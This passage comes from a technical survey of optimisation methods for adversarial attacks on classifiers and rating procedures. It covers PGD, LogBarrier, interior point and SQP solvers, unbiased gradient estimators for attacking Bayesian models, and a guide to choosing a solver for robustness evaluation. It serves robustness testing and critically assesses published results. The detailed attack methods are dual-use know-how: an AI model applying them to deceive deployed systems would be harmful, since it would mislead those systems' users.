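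The experiments tested attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified within a fixed ℓ₂ distance. On ImageNet, LogBarrier had to push the true class out of the model's top five predictions.

| Attack | MNIST, 2.3 | CIFAR-10 AllCNN, 120/255 | CIFAR-10 ResNeXt, 120/255 | ImageNet, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
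| LogBarrier | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| PGD | 52.6 | 86.6 | 59.8 | 90.0 |
| Boundary attack | 97.2 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 48.8 |

LogBarrier leads or ties everywhere, but the comparison favours it. The other attacks used the Foolbox library's default settings, except that the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, had up to 5,000 iterations. LogBarrier used settings tuned by its designers, with up to about 3,000 gradient steps per image for ℓ₂ and 25,000 for ℓ∞. PGD scored 52.6% on an undefended MNIST network, where every other attack exceeded 97%, which suggests that its default settings suited the task badly. LogBarrier's margins over PGD in the table are therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-tuned PGD.

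LogBarrier's advantage is smaller when measured by average distance. On MNIST, the mean ℓ₂ change was 1.29 for LogBarrier and 1.27 for Carlini–Wagner. On the ResNeXt network, the Boundary attack was slightly better than LogBarrier, with 0.111 against 0.121.

For ℓ∞, the only rival was iterative FGSM, which takes repeated sign steps like PGD. The following results are for adversarially trained networks.

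| Measure | LogBarrier | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, misclassified within 0.1 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, misclassified within 0.3 | 95.4% | 53.8% |
| MNIST, distance needed to fool 90% of images | 0.285 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10, misclassified within 4/255 | 23.4% | 31.6% |
| CIFAR-10, misclassified within 8/255 | 48.1% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10, distance needed to fool 90% of images | 0.096 | 0.138 |

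Finlay and colleagues emphasise the distance needed to fool the model on nearly all the images, and LogBarrier does much better on that measure. But at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 it is weaker by almost seven percentage points, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have overstated robust accuracy. LogBarrier seems most useful for the images that are hardest to attack, where a search that starts near the original tends to fail.

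They also argue that the attack easily overcomes vanishing gradients, because the barrier has little effect far from the boundary and the distance term still guides the search. To test this, they rescaled the softmax so that its probabilities saturated. On MNIST, LogBarrier still succeeded on 99.8% of images within a distance of 0.3, while iterative FGSM succeeded on only 32.9%. But on the CIFAR-10 ResNeXt network, LogBarrier's success rate within 8/255 fell from 98.7% to 54.4%. Rescaling does not change the network's decisions, so this drop was entirely a failure of the attack.

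Another test used an MNIST network whose training certified that it would misclassify at most 5.82% of images under any perturbation within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. Neither attack made it misclassify more than 3%. The true worst-case rate must lie between the higher of the two attacks' rates and 5.82%.

### Full-space and reduced-space formulations

LogBarrier avoided second derivatives. Parker and colleagues used the full primal-dual method and found that how large a network Ipopt could handle depends on how the optimization problem represents the network.

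In the full-space formulation, every unit has its own variables. For each layer l, the solver receives the constraints

z_l = W_l y_{l−1} + b_l and y_l = σ(z_l)

where y₀ is the image, z_l holds the inputs to the layer's units and y_l their outputs. The solver changes all these variables together, and they need not agree with each other until the end. Each nonlinear constraint is simple, but the matrix A has about as many nonzero entries as the network has parameters.

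In the reduced-space formulation, the solver receives a single vector constraint, y = NN(x), where NN is the whole network. PyTorch computes the output and its derivatives, and the hidden units never appear in the linear system. The problem has about 2,000 variables and 805 constraints, regardless of the number of hidden units. Its Hessian has about 307,000 nonzero entries, roughly the number of distinct pairs among 784 pixels.

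The Hessian of the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of the Hessians of the network's ten outputs. Parker and colleagues add a final layer that computes the weighted sum of the outputs, λᵀNN(x), and differentiate this scalar twice, which avoids computing ten separate Hessians.

Their test was the targeted ℓ₁ attack on MNIST digits described in the first section. All the networks had seven layers and smooth activations. The table gives the solve time in seconds, with the objective value (the ℓ₁ distance) in brackets.

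| Parameters | Full-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 (3.3) | 3 (3.3) | 2 (3.3) |
| 1 million | 348 (3.3) | 4 (3.3) | 4 (3.3) |
| 5 million | 11,536 (6.1) | 10 (5.9) | 5 (5.9) |
| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 (4.7) | 12 (4.8) |
| 70 million | not reported | 58 (2.0) | 8 (2.0) |
| 274 million | not reported | 45 (5.3) | 3 (5.3) |

For the network with 5 million parameters, the reduced-space run took 10 seconds and the full-space run took more than three hours. The full-space run needed 2,110 iterations, compared with 77 for the reduced-space run, and each iteration took far longer. It spent over 99% of its time inside the solver, probably factorising the large matrix. In the reduced-space run on the largest network, 81% of the CPU time went into computing the Hessian. A graphics processor speeds up this computation, which cut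 the total time from 45 seconds to 3.

The runs did not always find the same change. For the 5-million-parameter network, the full-space run returned a distance of 6.1 although a change of size 5.9 existed. For the 18-million-parameter network, moving the same formulation from CPU to GPU changed the result from 4.7 to 4.8. Small rounding differences can lead a local search to a different solution, so neither figure is a reliable robustness radius. On a second problem, power grid operation, every completed run reached the same objective value. Ipopt's tolerance was the same in both cases, so the results probably varied because the attack problem has several local optima.

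The reduced-space form, which hides the network from the solver, also has disadvantages. A global solver such as CPLEX cannot use it, because proving that a solution is optimal requires access to the individual constraints. Kinks may also cause more trouble in this form. In the experiments by Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer, Ipopt's failures on small ReLU networks occurred when it worked on the networks directly. The advantage of the reduced-space form may therefore be limited to smooth networks.

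Ipopt runs only on the CPU, even when PyTorch uses a GPU. Standard factorisation methods reorder rows and columns as they go, and this pivoting is hard to do efficiently on a GPU. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) describes IPMs that avoid pivoting. They eliminate more variables algebraically, which leaves a smaller, denser system. In some versions the matrix has only positive eigenvalues, so the solver can factorise it without pivoting. For Parker and colleagues' largest reduced-space attack, the solver took only 19% of the three seconds, so a GPU solver would have saved little time, though it could save more for the full-space form.

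The results show that a network with hundreds of millions of parameters need not slow an IPM much. They are weaker evidence about large images, because every input had only 784 values and the dense Hessian grows with the square of that number. Parker and colleagues report no success rate over a test set and no comparison with PGD or another specialised attack, so how well their method tests robustness remains unknown.

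### An attack on image-quality ratings

Other IPMs, including the default algorithm of fmincon, MATLAB's constrained optimiser, share Ipopt's weaknesses as a local solver. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) uses fmincon to attack a statistical procedure instead of a neural network. The procedure combines people's ratings of image quality, giving less weight to unreliable raters. The attacker adds fake raters and chooses their ratings to make the combined scores as wrong as possible.

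Each simulated dataset had 30 honest raters and 20 images. Five attackers rated every image on a continuous scale from 1 to 5, which gives 100 variables with simple bounds. The objective was the squared error of the combined scores relative to the known true quality. Saupe treated the scoring procedure as a black box and estimated each gradient by changing one rating at a time, so every gradient took 100 extra evaluations. He ran the solver once from a random start on each of 250 datasets.

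The table shows the average root-mean-square error after the attack. Before it, the error was about 0.1.

| Scoring method | Error after the attack | Attackers' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| MAZsoft | 0.265 | 18% |
| ZREC | 0.360 | 52% |
| Plain average | 0.367 | 14% |
| SUREAL | 0.372 | 98% |
| CBsoft | 0.385 | 16% |

MAZsoft reduces the weight of raters whose scores lie far from the average, and it withstood the attack best. ZREC and SUREAL use more elaborate models of the raters but did about as badly as a plain average, which weights attackers and honest raters equally. SUREAL gave all the weight to a single attacker in 245 of the 250 attacks on it.

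The SUREAL result also raises doubts about the solver. An attacker who fully controls the scores could rate good images 1 and bad images 5, which would cause an error several times larger than 0.372. Perhaps SUREAL gives one rater full control only when that rater's scores stay close to everyone else's, or the solver may have stopped at a poor local optimum. Saupe used one random start per dataset, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and acknowledges that the results may depend on initialisation and local optima.

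The solver also limited which scoring methods Saupe could attack in the continuous experiment, because an IPM needs a smooth objective. He left out methods that reject suspicious raters outright, since a tiny change in one rating can make their combined scores jump. He attacked several of these in a separate experiment with whole-number ratings, using a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. With three simple rejection rules, the error stayed between 0.206 and 0.217. With another, which is part of an international standard, it rose to 1.58 because the rule wrongly rejected most of the honest raters.

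## Objectives known only through random samples

The solvers in the previous sections use exact values and gradients, which an attacker on a Bayesian model rarely has. Such a model averages its predictions over a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each parameter setting after training. The attacker usually has to estimate these averages from randomly drawn settings, so two evaluations at the same input give different values.

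### How noise disrupts a solver

Suppose every estimate of J and its slope in the one-covariate regression attack has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. PGD's last step, from u = 1.414 to the optimum at 1.5, lowers J by only 0.024. A line search that compares one noisy estimate of J at each end of the step would reject this correct step more than a third of the time.

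Sampling noise affects curvature estimates more. If the solver divides the difference between the slopes at two points 0.01 apart by that distance, the error has a standard deviation of about 7, while the true curvature at u = 1.5 is 0.72. Placing the points 0.5 apart reduces the standard deviation to 0.14, but the solver then estimates the average curvature over a quarter of the permitted interval.

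Stopping tests also become unreliable. If the budget allows u = 2, the true slope there is zero. A test that requires an estimated slope below 0.001 passes at that point less than 2% of the time, and almost as often where the true slope is 0.03.

Stochastic gradient descent avoids these tests by taking steps of a preset size along the estimated gradient. It relies on the errors cancelling over many steps. With a constant step size, the search keeps moving around the optimum. The classical remedy is to shrink the steps, for example in proportion to 1/t at step t. Arce and colleagues combine this kind of descent with projection onto the budget. Both of their published algorithms use a constant learning rate and return the last point.

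The errors cancel only if the gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Simple sampling does not give an unbiased estimate for either of the attacks that Arce and colleagues study.

### Point predictions

In the first attack, the attacker moves an average μ(x′) = E[g(x′, y)] towards a target G by minimising (μ(x′) − G)². The gradient is

2(μ(x′) − G) ∇μ(x′)

and the second factor is itself an average:

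∇μ(x′) = E[∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) ∇log π(y | x′, w)]

Here w stands for the model's parameters and π(y | x′, w) is the likelihood of outcome y under those parameters. The logarithm term appears because changing the input also changes how likely each outcome is.

The gradient is a product of two averages, and estimating both from the same samples biases the result. Suppose a model predicts wx, where w is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the attacker minimizes the squared difference between the mean prediction and 1. At x = 1 the mean is exactly 1, so the true gradient is zero. But if the attacker draws one weight and uses it in both factors, the estimate is either 2(0 − 1) × 0 = 0 or 2(2 − 1) × 2 = 4, which averages to 2. Descent therefore settles around x = 0.5 instead of 1. With N reused samples it settles around N/(N + 1), so larger samples reduce the bias but don't remove it.

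If the attacker draws a separate weight for each factor, the four equally likely products are 0, −4, 0 and 4, which average zero. Each step of the point attack therefore goes as follows:

1. Draw N parameter settings from the posterior and an outcome for each, and estimate μ.
2. Draw M new pairs and estimate ∇μ.
3. Multiply the two factors, step against the result and project onto the budget.

### The bias in a ratio of averages

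In the second attack, the attacker wants the whole predictive distribution to match a target distribution. The gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

−E_y{ E_w[∇π(y | x′, w)] / E_w[π(y | x′, w)] }

where y comes from the target and w from the posterior. Sampling estimates the numerator and the denominator without bias, but not their ratio.

An example with one fixed value of y and two equally likely parameter settings, A and B, shows this. Under A, the likelihood of y is 0.4 and its slope with respect to the input is 0.4. Under B, the likelihood is 0.1 and the slope is −0.2. The true ratio is the average slope divided by the average likelihood, 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, so the attacker should increase the input. A single sample gives a ratio of either 1 or −2, and the average of these, −0.5, has the wrong sign.

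| Samples in each ratio | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.32 |
| Exact value | 0.40 |

Taking more steps does not help, because every step has the same bias. The error roughly halves when the number of samples doubles, which matches a general result in *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (Goda, Hironaka and colleagues, 2020). The paper studies how to choose informative experiments, a problem whose gradient contains the same kind of ratio. In its simplest test, searches with one sample per ratio went in the wrong direction, and those with two hardly moved. Searches with more samples made good progress at first but then settled at the wrong point.

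### The multi-level correction

Goda and colleagues removed the bias with a multi-level Monte Carlo method, which Arce and colleagues adapted for their attack. It writes the exact ratio as the one-sample average plus a series of corrections, each for doubling the sample. In the example, the series is −0.5 + 0.45 + 0.26 + 0.11 + …, which adds up to 0.4. Computing every term would take infinitely many samples, so the method picks one at random:

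1. Choose a level ℓ = 0, 1, 2, … with probability ω_ℓ, proportional to 2^(−τℓ).
2. Draw M₀2^ℓ parameter settings, where M₀ is the sample size at level 0.
3. At level 0, compute the ratio. At any higher level, compute the ratio from all the samples and subtract the average of the ratios from the two halves.
4. Divide the result by ω_ℓ.

Dividing by each level's probability makes up for how rarely the method samples that level, so the average over all levels is the exact ratio. With τ = 1.5 and M₀ = 1, level 1 has a probability of 0.23. If its two samples are both A or both B, the correction is zero. If there is one of each, the correction is 0.4 − (1 − 2)/2 = 0.9, and dividing by 0.23 gives about 3.9. Single estimates can be far from 0.4, and the attacker averages R of them at each step.

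The expected number of posterior samples per step is

R M₀ (1 − 2^(−τ)) / (1 − 2^(−(τ−1))), for τ > 1

which is about 2.2RM₀ at τ = 1.5 and 8RM₀ at τ = 1.1. A larger τ saves samples but visits the high levels so rarely that the variance can become infinite. If the mean square of the corrections falls like 2^(−βℓ), the variance is finite for τ below β. Subtracting the average of both halves matters here. Goda and colleagues proved that β can then reach 2 under suitable conditions, whereas subtracting the ratio from only one half seems to give β = 1, which leaves no usable τ.

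In practice β is unknown. On a drug-sampling problem, Goda and colleagues measured β as 0.80 at the start of the search and 1.47 at the end, both below the τ of 1.5 that they used. They saw no sign of infinite variance, but left the choice of τ to future research. Arce and colleagues set τ heuristically.

The published attack draws a single y at each step and uses it for all R estimates, so raising R does not reduce the noise from y. The correction also works only for steps along the gradient itself, not for sign steps like those in ℓ∞ PGD. If an estimate is −1 four times out of five and 6 otherwise, its average of 0.4 has the right sign, but most sign steps would go the wrong way.

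### Results on three regression data sets

Arce and colleagues checked both gradient estimates on a synthetic regression problem with a known gradient and found no visible bias. They then attacked Bayesian linear regressions on data about white wine quality, building heating loads and California house values. The target of the point attack was twice the average response in the training data. The target of the distribution attack was a normal distribution with twice the original predicted mean and four times the variance. The table shows how far the predictions remained from these targets under ℓ₂ budgets of 0.2 and 0.5.

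| Data set | Distance measure | No attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Root-mean-square gap to target mean | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Energy | Root-mean-square gap to target mean | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| Housing | Root-mean-square gap to target mean | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| Wine | Divergence from target distribution | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy | Divergence from target distribution | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
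| Housing | Divergence from target distribution | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The point attacks seem close to optimal. In a linear regression, the best attack moves the mean in proportion to the budget until it reaches the target. On the wine data, the gap to the target shrank by 1.87 at a budget of 0.2, so proportional progress would shrink it by 4.68 at 0.5. It actually shrank by 4.55, and the energy results fit about as well.

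For the housing data, the divergence from the target rises from 0.82 to 0.89 when the budget grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The best attainable divergence cannot rise, because every input allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.5. The increase may be noise, since the reported intervals of about 0.25 either side overlap. It may also be due to incomplete optimisation. The larger budget moved the predictions much further from the originals, with a divergence of 11.35 instead of 2.85, but brought them no closer to the target. In either case, 0.89 is not a reliable measure of what an attacker can do with a budget of 0.5.

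For comparison, Arce and colleagues built a version of the fast gradient sign method that uses a single sampled estimate of the gradient. On the synthetic problem, it did about as well as the iterative attack up to a budget of 0.3, where the mean reaches its target. A one-step attack cannot stop at a target, so a larger budget can make it overshoot.

The budgets in this comparison are hard to interpret. The one-step baseline attack moves all 11 wine covariates by ε, which gives a change with an ℓ₂ length of 3.3ε, so without a further projection it was allowed a larger change than the attack it was compared with. In the synthetic experiment, the true weights were −1 and 2, so an ℓ₂ change of 0.2 can move the predicted mean by at most about 0.45, yet the paper reports a rise from −0.5 to 1.9. The budget there was probably measured on a different scale.

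### Bayesian neural networks

The same attacks do not need a formula for the posterior, so they also work on Bayesian neural networks. On the wine data, Arce and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of three units. They imagined a winery that misreports its measurements to raise the wine's expected market value from 1.4 to 3. The point attack reached the target with a budget of 0.5, while the one-step attack needed a larger budget and was less stable. In a distribution attack with a budget of 0.7, the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9.

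They also tested attackers with incomplete knowledge. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker who knew only the seven most predictive of the 11 measurements missed the target value by 0.43, while one who knew only the seven least predictive missed by 1.36. In the distribution attack, the attacker who knew the seven most predictive measurements did better at small budgets than an attacker with full knowledge. A fully informed attacker could have chosen the same input, so the full-knowledge attack cannot have found the optimum at those budgets.

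The classification experiment used MNIST digits and a network with two hidden layers of ten units each. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. It was low for digits and higher for images of letters, so it could help flag unfamiliar inputs. The goal of the attacks was to raise entropy for digits and lower it for letters. Raising it was easier, but with a budget of 0.5, attacking either the digits or the letters almost eliminated the difference between them. For digits, the distribution attack was stronger than the point attack.

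The results show that an attacker can manipulate the stated uncertainty of small models, though only two tiny networks were tested. There was no exact optimum to compare against, so the results do not establish how much stronger an attack could be.

### Fixing the samples

If the attacker uses the same parameter samples at two nearby inputs, much of the noise in the comparison cancels. Sample average approximation uses one fixed set of samples throughout the attack, which makes the estimated objective a deterministic function. Its gradient can be computed exactly, its values at different inputs are comparable, and it is smooth if the model is smooth. SQP and interior point methods can optimize it without being modified. The posterior does not depend on the attacked input, so the attacker can also store one large set of samples and reuse it for every image.

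The method has worked well for fitting Bayesian models. *VISA* (2024) reports that combining fixed samples with a standard second-order optimiser can save substantial computation and make convergence more reliable. *Sample Average Approximation for Black-Box VI* (2023) uses fixed samples to choose step sizes by line search.

But the solver may fit the particular samples instead of the true average. In the regression attack, suppose the attacker treats the prediction as normally distributed and estimates its variance from four sampled weights, −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their mean square is 2.5 instead of the true 1, so the estimated variance is 1 + 2.5u². At u = 1.265 this equals the target of 5, and the divergence appears to be zero. The true variance there is 2.6 and the true divergence is 0.135, more than twice the 0.054 at u = 1.5. The poor optimum at u = −0.5 also remains, because fixing the samples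 removes the noise but leaves the objective non-convex.

The risk of overfitting to the samples grows with the number of variables the solver can adjust. *Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective* (2023) warns that a sufficiently flexible approximation leads to a degenerate solution. An attacker who adjusts thousands of pixels against a few dozen parameter samples may face a similar problem. Testing the final input on many fresh samples shows whether the attack works.

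In *Retrospective Approximation Sequential Quadratic Programming for Stochastic Optimization*, Berahas, Bollapragada and Gupta (2025) solve a sequence of such problems with growing sample sets. SQP starts each problem from the previous solution and solves it only as accurately as the sample size justifies. Early steps are therefore fast, and the solver keeps its line search and curvature estimates. For equality constraints, they prove that reducing the tolerance tenfold requires on the order of 100 times as many linear systems and 10,000 times as many sampled gradients.

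### Stochastic SQP and interior point methods

Another option is to redesign the solver to tolerate noise. Berahas and colleagues note that most stochastic SQP methods handle only equality constraints, and that few combine line searches with curvature estimates. The restriction to equality constraints matters for attacks because a perturbation budget is an inequality constraint.

Work on interior point methods began with simple bounds on the variables, as in *A Stochastic-Gradient-based Interior-Point Algorithm for Solving Smooth Bound-Constrained Optimization Problems* (Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues, 2023). *Single-Loop Deterministic and Stochastic Interior-Point Algorithms for Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization* (Curtis, Jiang and Wang, 2024) extended the approach to nonlinear constraints with a method that uses gradient estimates but no objective values.

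Fang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method*, combine sequential quadratic programming with an interior point method. Each time their solver halves its trust-region radius, it needs four times as many gradient samples and up to 16 times as many samples of the objective. It lowers the barrier weight only after a separate gradient estimate suggests that the current barrier problem is nearly solved. They prove that, with probability one, every limit point of the iterates at which the solver lowers this weight satisfies the KKT conditions.

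The method was tested on 37 standard problems with fewer than 1,000 variables, with noise added to the objective but not to the constraints. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within a fixed sampling budget.

| Method | Noise variance 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New solver, identity as Hessian | 92 | 78 | 68 | 59 |
| New solver, Hessian from one sample | 95 | 81 | 68 | 57 |
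| New solver, average of 50 Hessians | 100 | 81 | 70 | 49 |
| Identity as Hessian, one gradient sample per step | 100 | 81 | 59 | 32 |
| Earlier line-search SQP | 76 | 70 | 57 | 41 |

Adaptive sampling helps when the noise is strong, but second derivatives do not. At the highest noise level, the identity matrix did best, although it beat the single-sample Hessian by only one problem. The theory also requires more samples than the experiments allowed. At the two highest noise levels, the median sample size of the identity version reached the cap of 10,000.

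Other work assumes that the noise has a known upper limit. *A Noise Tolerant SQP Algorithm for Inequality Constrained Optimization* (Oztoprak and Byrd, 2026) lets the merit function rise by up to twice the possible error in its value, so that noise cannot block the line search. It also relaxes the linearised constraints when noise makes them inconsistent. The error in the answer is then proportional to the noise level. *An Interior-Point Algorithm for Continuous Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization* (Curtis, Dezfulian and Waechter, 2025) proves a similar result for an interior point method.

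These two methods allow noise in the constraints, which is necessary for the min-radius form when a Bayesian classifier's averaged scores define the decision boundary. The solvers of Berahas et al. and Fang et al. assume exact constraints, so they suit the max-loss form, where only the objective is random.

In October 2026, Curtis, Qu and Robinson dropped the requirement for unbiased gradients in *A Stochastic Proximal-Gradient Method for Regularized Generally Constrained Continuous Optimization*. They proved that, for problems with nonlinear equality constraints and nonnegative variables, their method comes within a tolerance of the KKT conditions, with high probability, in a number of iterations proportional to the inverse square of that tolerance. An attacker could put a budget in this form by adding slack variables. The published tests of Berahas and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues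 cover standard optimisation problems and logistic regression, so it is not known how well stochastic SQP would attack a Bayesian neural network.

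## Choosing a solver for a given attack

A few questions about the attack let an evaluator rule out most solvers before running any of them. The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the problem have a structure that allows a global solution? | Use the global method | Go on |
| 2. Are the gradients exact? | Go on | With noisy gradients, fix the random samples or take stochastic gradient steps; with no gradients, use an evolution strategy or direct search |
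| 3. Is projection onto the feasible set cheap? | Use PGD with an adaptive step size, such as Auto-PGD | Use Frank–Wolfe if it is easy to minimise a linear function over the set; otherwise go on |
| 4. Are the objective and constraints smooth? | Use SQP or an interior point method | Use a primal-dual proximal method for a simple distance, or PyGRANSO for general constraints |
| 5a. Are there at most a few thousand inputs? | A dense Hessian is practical | Use Hessian-vector products, a limited-memory estimate or a first-order augmented Lagrangian method |
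| 5b. Are there few inequality constraints? | Prefer SQP | Prefer an interior point method |
| 6. Is a good starting point available? | Prefer SQP | Prefer an interior point method with a large first barrier weight, and restart it |

### Global structure and missing gradients

A global method is worth trying first because it determines whether a better attack exists, which no local solver can do. One may be available if the problem has a quadratic objective over a ball, or an objective that depends on the input through only one or two numbers. If the attacker controls only two or three inputs, a fine grid will also get close to the global optimum.

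Sampling noise does the most harm to SQP and interior point methods, but both work if the attacker fixes the random samples.

An attacker who sees only the model's output scores has no gradients. Estimating them by changing one pixel value at a time is slow because a 299 × 299 colour photograph has 268,203 values. Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead add different random noise to many copies of the image and average the noise vectors, weighting each by the resulting objective value. This average points roughly along the gradient.

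*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) compares NES with a method that moves a population of trial inputs towards their weighted average. Inputs with better objective values get exponentially more weight, and inputs far from the average receive more noise. This method beat comparable methods on targeted CIFAR-10 and untargeted ImageNet attacks, but it was the weakest on targeted ImageNet attacks, which are harder. NES is therefore the safer choice for a difficult problem.

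### PGD and Frank–Wolfe on simple sets

PGD is the natural first choice for the max-loss form with an ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ budget, because projection is fast and almost all the running time goes to computing gradients. With thousands of variables, SQP may spend much of its time solving subproblems instead.

The Frank–Wolfe method needs no projection. At each step, it finds the feasible point v that minimises the linear approximation of the objective, and moves a fraction γ of the way there:

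xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + γ(v − xₖ)

Both xₖ and v are feasible, so if the set is convex, every point between them is feasible too. In the running example, with γ = 0.5 and a start at u = 0.5, v is always 1.5 and the search visits 1, 1.25 and 1.375. It halves the distance to the optimum at each step but never reaches it, whereas PGD reached it in three steps. From u = −0.1 it moves toward the poor optimum at −0.5, as PGD does.

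*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2018) adds momentum to Frank–Wolfe and gives a formula for v, the point each step moves towards, for every ℓp budget. For p above 1, each entry of v differs from the original image by an amount proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), where g is the gradient. With g = (3, −1), the first entry changes nine times as much as the second for p = 1.5, three times as much for ℓ₂ and equally for ℓ∞. The formula makes Frank–Wolfe useful for distances such as ℓ₁.₅ and ℓ₈, whose projections have no formula. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards moves pixels back towards the original image, so the result stays within the budget but may not use all of it.

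The convergence guarantee is no better than PGD's, and the search may still end at a poor stationary point.

Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 250 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. PGD needed an average of 8.7 gradient steps, compared with 5.0 for PGD with momentum and 4.8 for Frank–Wolfe, so momentum accounts for most of the saving over plain PGD. Frank–Wolfe changed the images much less, by 0.019 compared with 0.049 for both versions of PGD. However, all three attacks fooled the undefended network on every image, so the test could not show which is strongest. An evaluator who wants small changes would do better to use an attack that minimises their size directly.

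*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) avoids projection in another way, by including the distance limit in the loss. The paper reports that its targeted attack was 0.9–4.2% more successful on CIFAR-10 and 8.6–13.6% more on ImageNet than earlier leading attacks, and took 11–19% less time. Auto-PGD also found more adversarial examples with a simpler version of this loss, so the change of solver does not explain the whole gain.

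### Primal-dual attacks for distances with kinks

The min-radius form has no cheap projection, and the distance it minimises often has kinks. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, handle both problems without second derivatives. They minimise λ‖δ‖ plus a classification loss, and adjust the weight λ during the run instead of restarting for every value. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Take a gradient step on the loss, ignoring the distance.
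2. Shrink the change δ with a proximal operator, which minimises the weighted distance plus half the squared ℓ₂ distance from the current δ.
3. Raise λ if the model is wrong, so that later steps shrink δ further, and lower λ if the model is still right.

For ℓ₁, the proximal operator shrinks every entry toward zero by the same amount and sets entries smaller than that amount to exactly zero, so the kink at zero causes no trouble. If the amount is 0.1, (0.5, −0.05) becomes (0.4, 0). For ℓ∞, the operator lowers the largest entries to a common ceiling, so several pixels can shrink at once. If the total reduction is 0.3, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.1).

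Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD, plus at most about as much work as sorting the pixel values. One run also gives a radius, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget.

Matyasko and Chau tested their attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with three networks and five budgets per network. The table gives the average robust accuracy in per cent, with 100 random starts per attack.

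| Distance | PGD | FAB | Primal-dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 31.65 | 31.61 | 30.83 |
| ℓ₂ | 36.90 | 36.63 | 35.89 |
| ℓ₁ | 26.46 | 21.49 | 18.36 |

Across three data sets and four distances, the primal-dual attack had the lowest average in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was ℓ∞ on a reduced version of ImageNet, where PGD reached 27.39% and the primal-dual attack 27.54%. The comparison did not include Auto-PGD, so the use of an outdated form of PGD may explain part of the large ℓ₁ gap.

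### Augmented Lagrangian methods for general constraints

A penalty method can handle almost any constraint, but it satisfies the constraint accurately only if the penalty weight is very large, which makes the problem badly scaled. An augmented Lagrangian method adds a multiplier that takes over most of the work. For one constraint c(x) ≤ 0, it alternates between two updates:

minimise f(x) + max(0, λ + ρc(x))²/(2ρ) over x, then set λ to max(0, λ + ρc(x))

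In the running example, the upper limit gives c = u − 1.5. With ρ = 1 and λ = 0, the minimum on the right is at u = 1.651, outside the budget. One multiplier update moves it to 1.558, and a second moves it to 1.523. Further updates bring it closer to 1.5 without changing ρ. With a plain penalty of the same weight, the minimum would stay at 1.651, and reducing the violation to 0.01 would require a weight of about 24.

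*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to data whose features depend on each other, such as loan applications, where debts and income must be consistent. The attack, CAP, minimises the ℓ₂ change subject to the feature constraints and misclassification. It takes only one gradient step between multiplier updates, and at intervals it raises ρ for any constraint that the current input still violates.

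The table compares CAP with PGD and with MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that also respects the constraints. It shows the percentage of attacks that fooled the model and satisfied every constraint, with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.4 and 300 iterations.

| Data | CAP | MoEvA2 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 45.2 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Network traffic | 83.8 | 63.4 | 2.2 |
| Medical devices | 97.8 | 95.2 | 12.6 |
| Water treatment | 91.2 | 89.0 | 32.8 |
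| Water distribution | 25.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

PGD did badly because this version ignored the feature constraints, so its scores are not evidence against projection. On the two water data sets, the only feature constraint was a linear inequality learned from the data. Projection onto such a constraint has a simple formula, and PGD with that projection would have been a fairer comparison.

With 625 iterations and a population ten times larger, MoEvA2 overtook CAP on loans (69.4% to 56.6%) and slightly on network traffic. With these settings, each of its iterations took 6 to 108 times as long as CAP's. CAP is therefore a good first attack on constrained data, but a genetic algorithm such as MoEvA2 is worth adding if time allows.

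### Memory for second derivatives

A dense Hessian for n inputs has n² entries, each of which takes four bytes in 32-bit arithmetic. A limited-memory estimate such as L-BFGS instead stores the last few steps and the change in gradient each one produced. The table compares the memory needed for the Hessian with that needed for ten pairs of steps and gradient changes.

| Inputs | Example | Dense Hessian | Ten L-BFGS pairs |
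|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | MNIST digit | 2.5 MB | 0.06 MB |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 image | 38 MB | 0.25 MB |
| 150,528 | 224 × 224 colour photograph | 91 GB | 12 MB |

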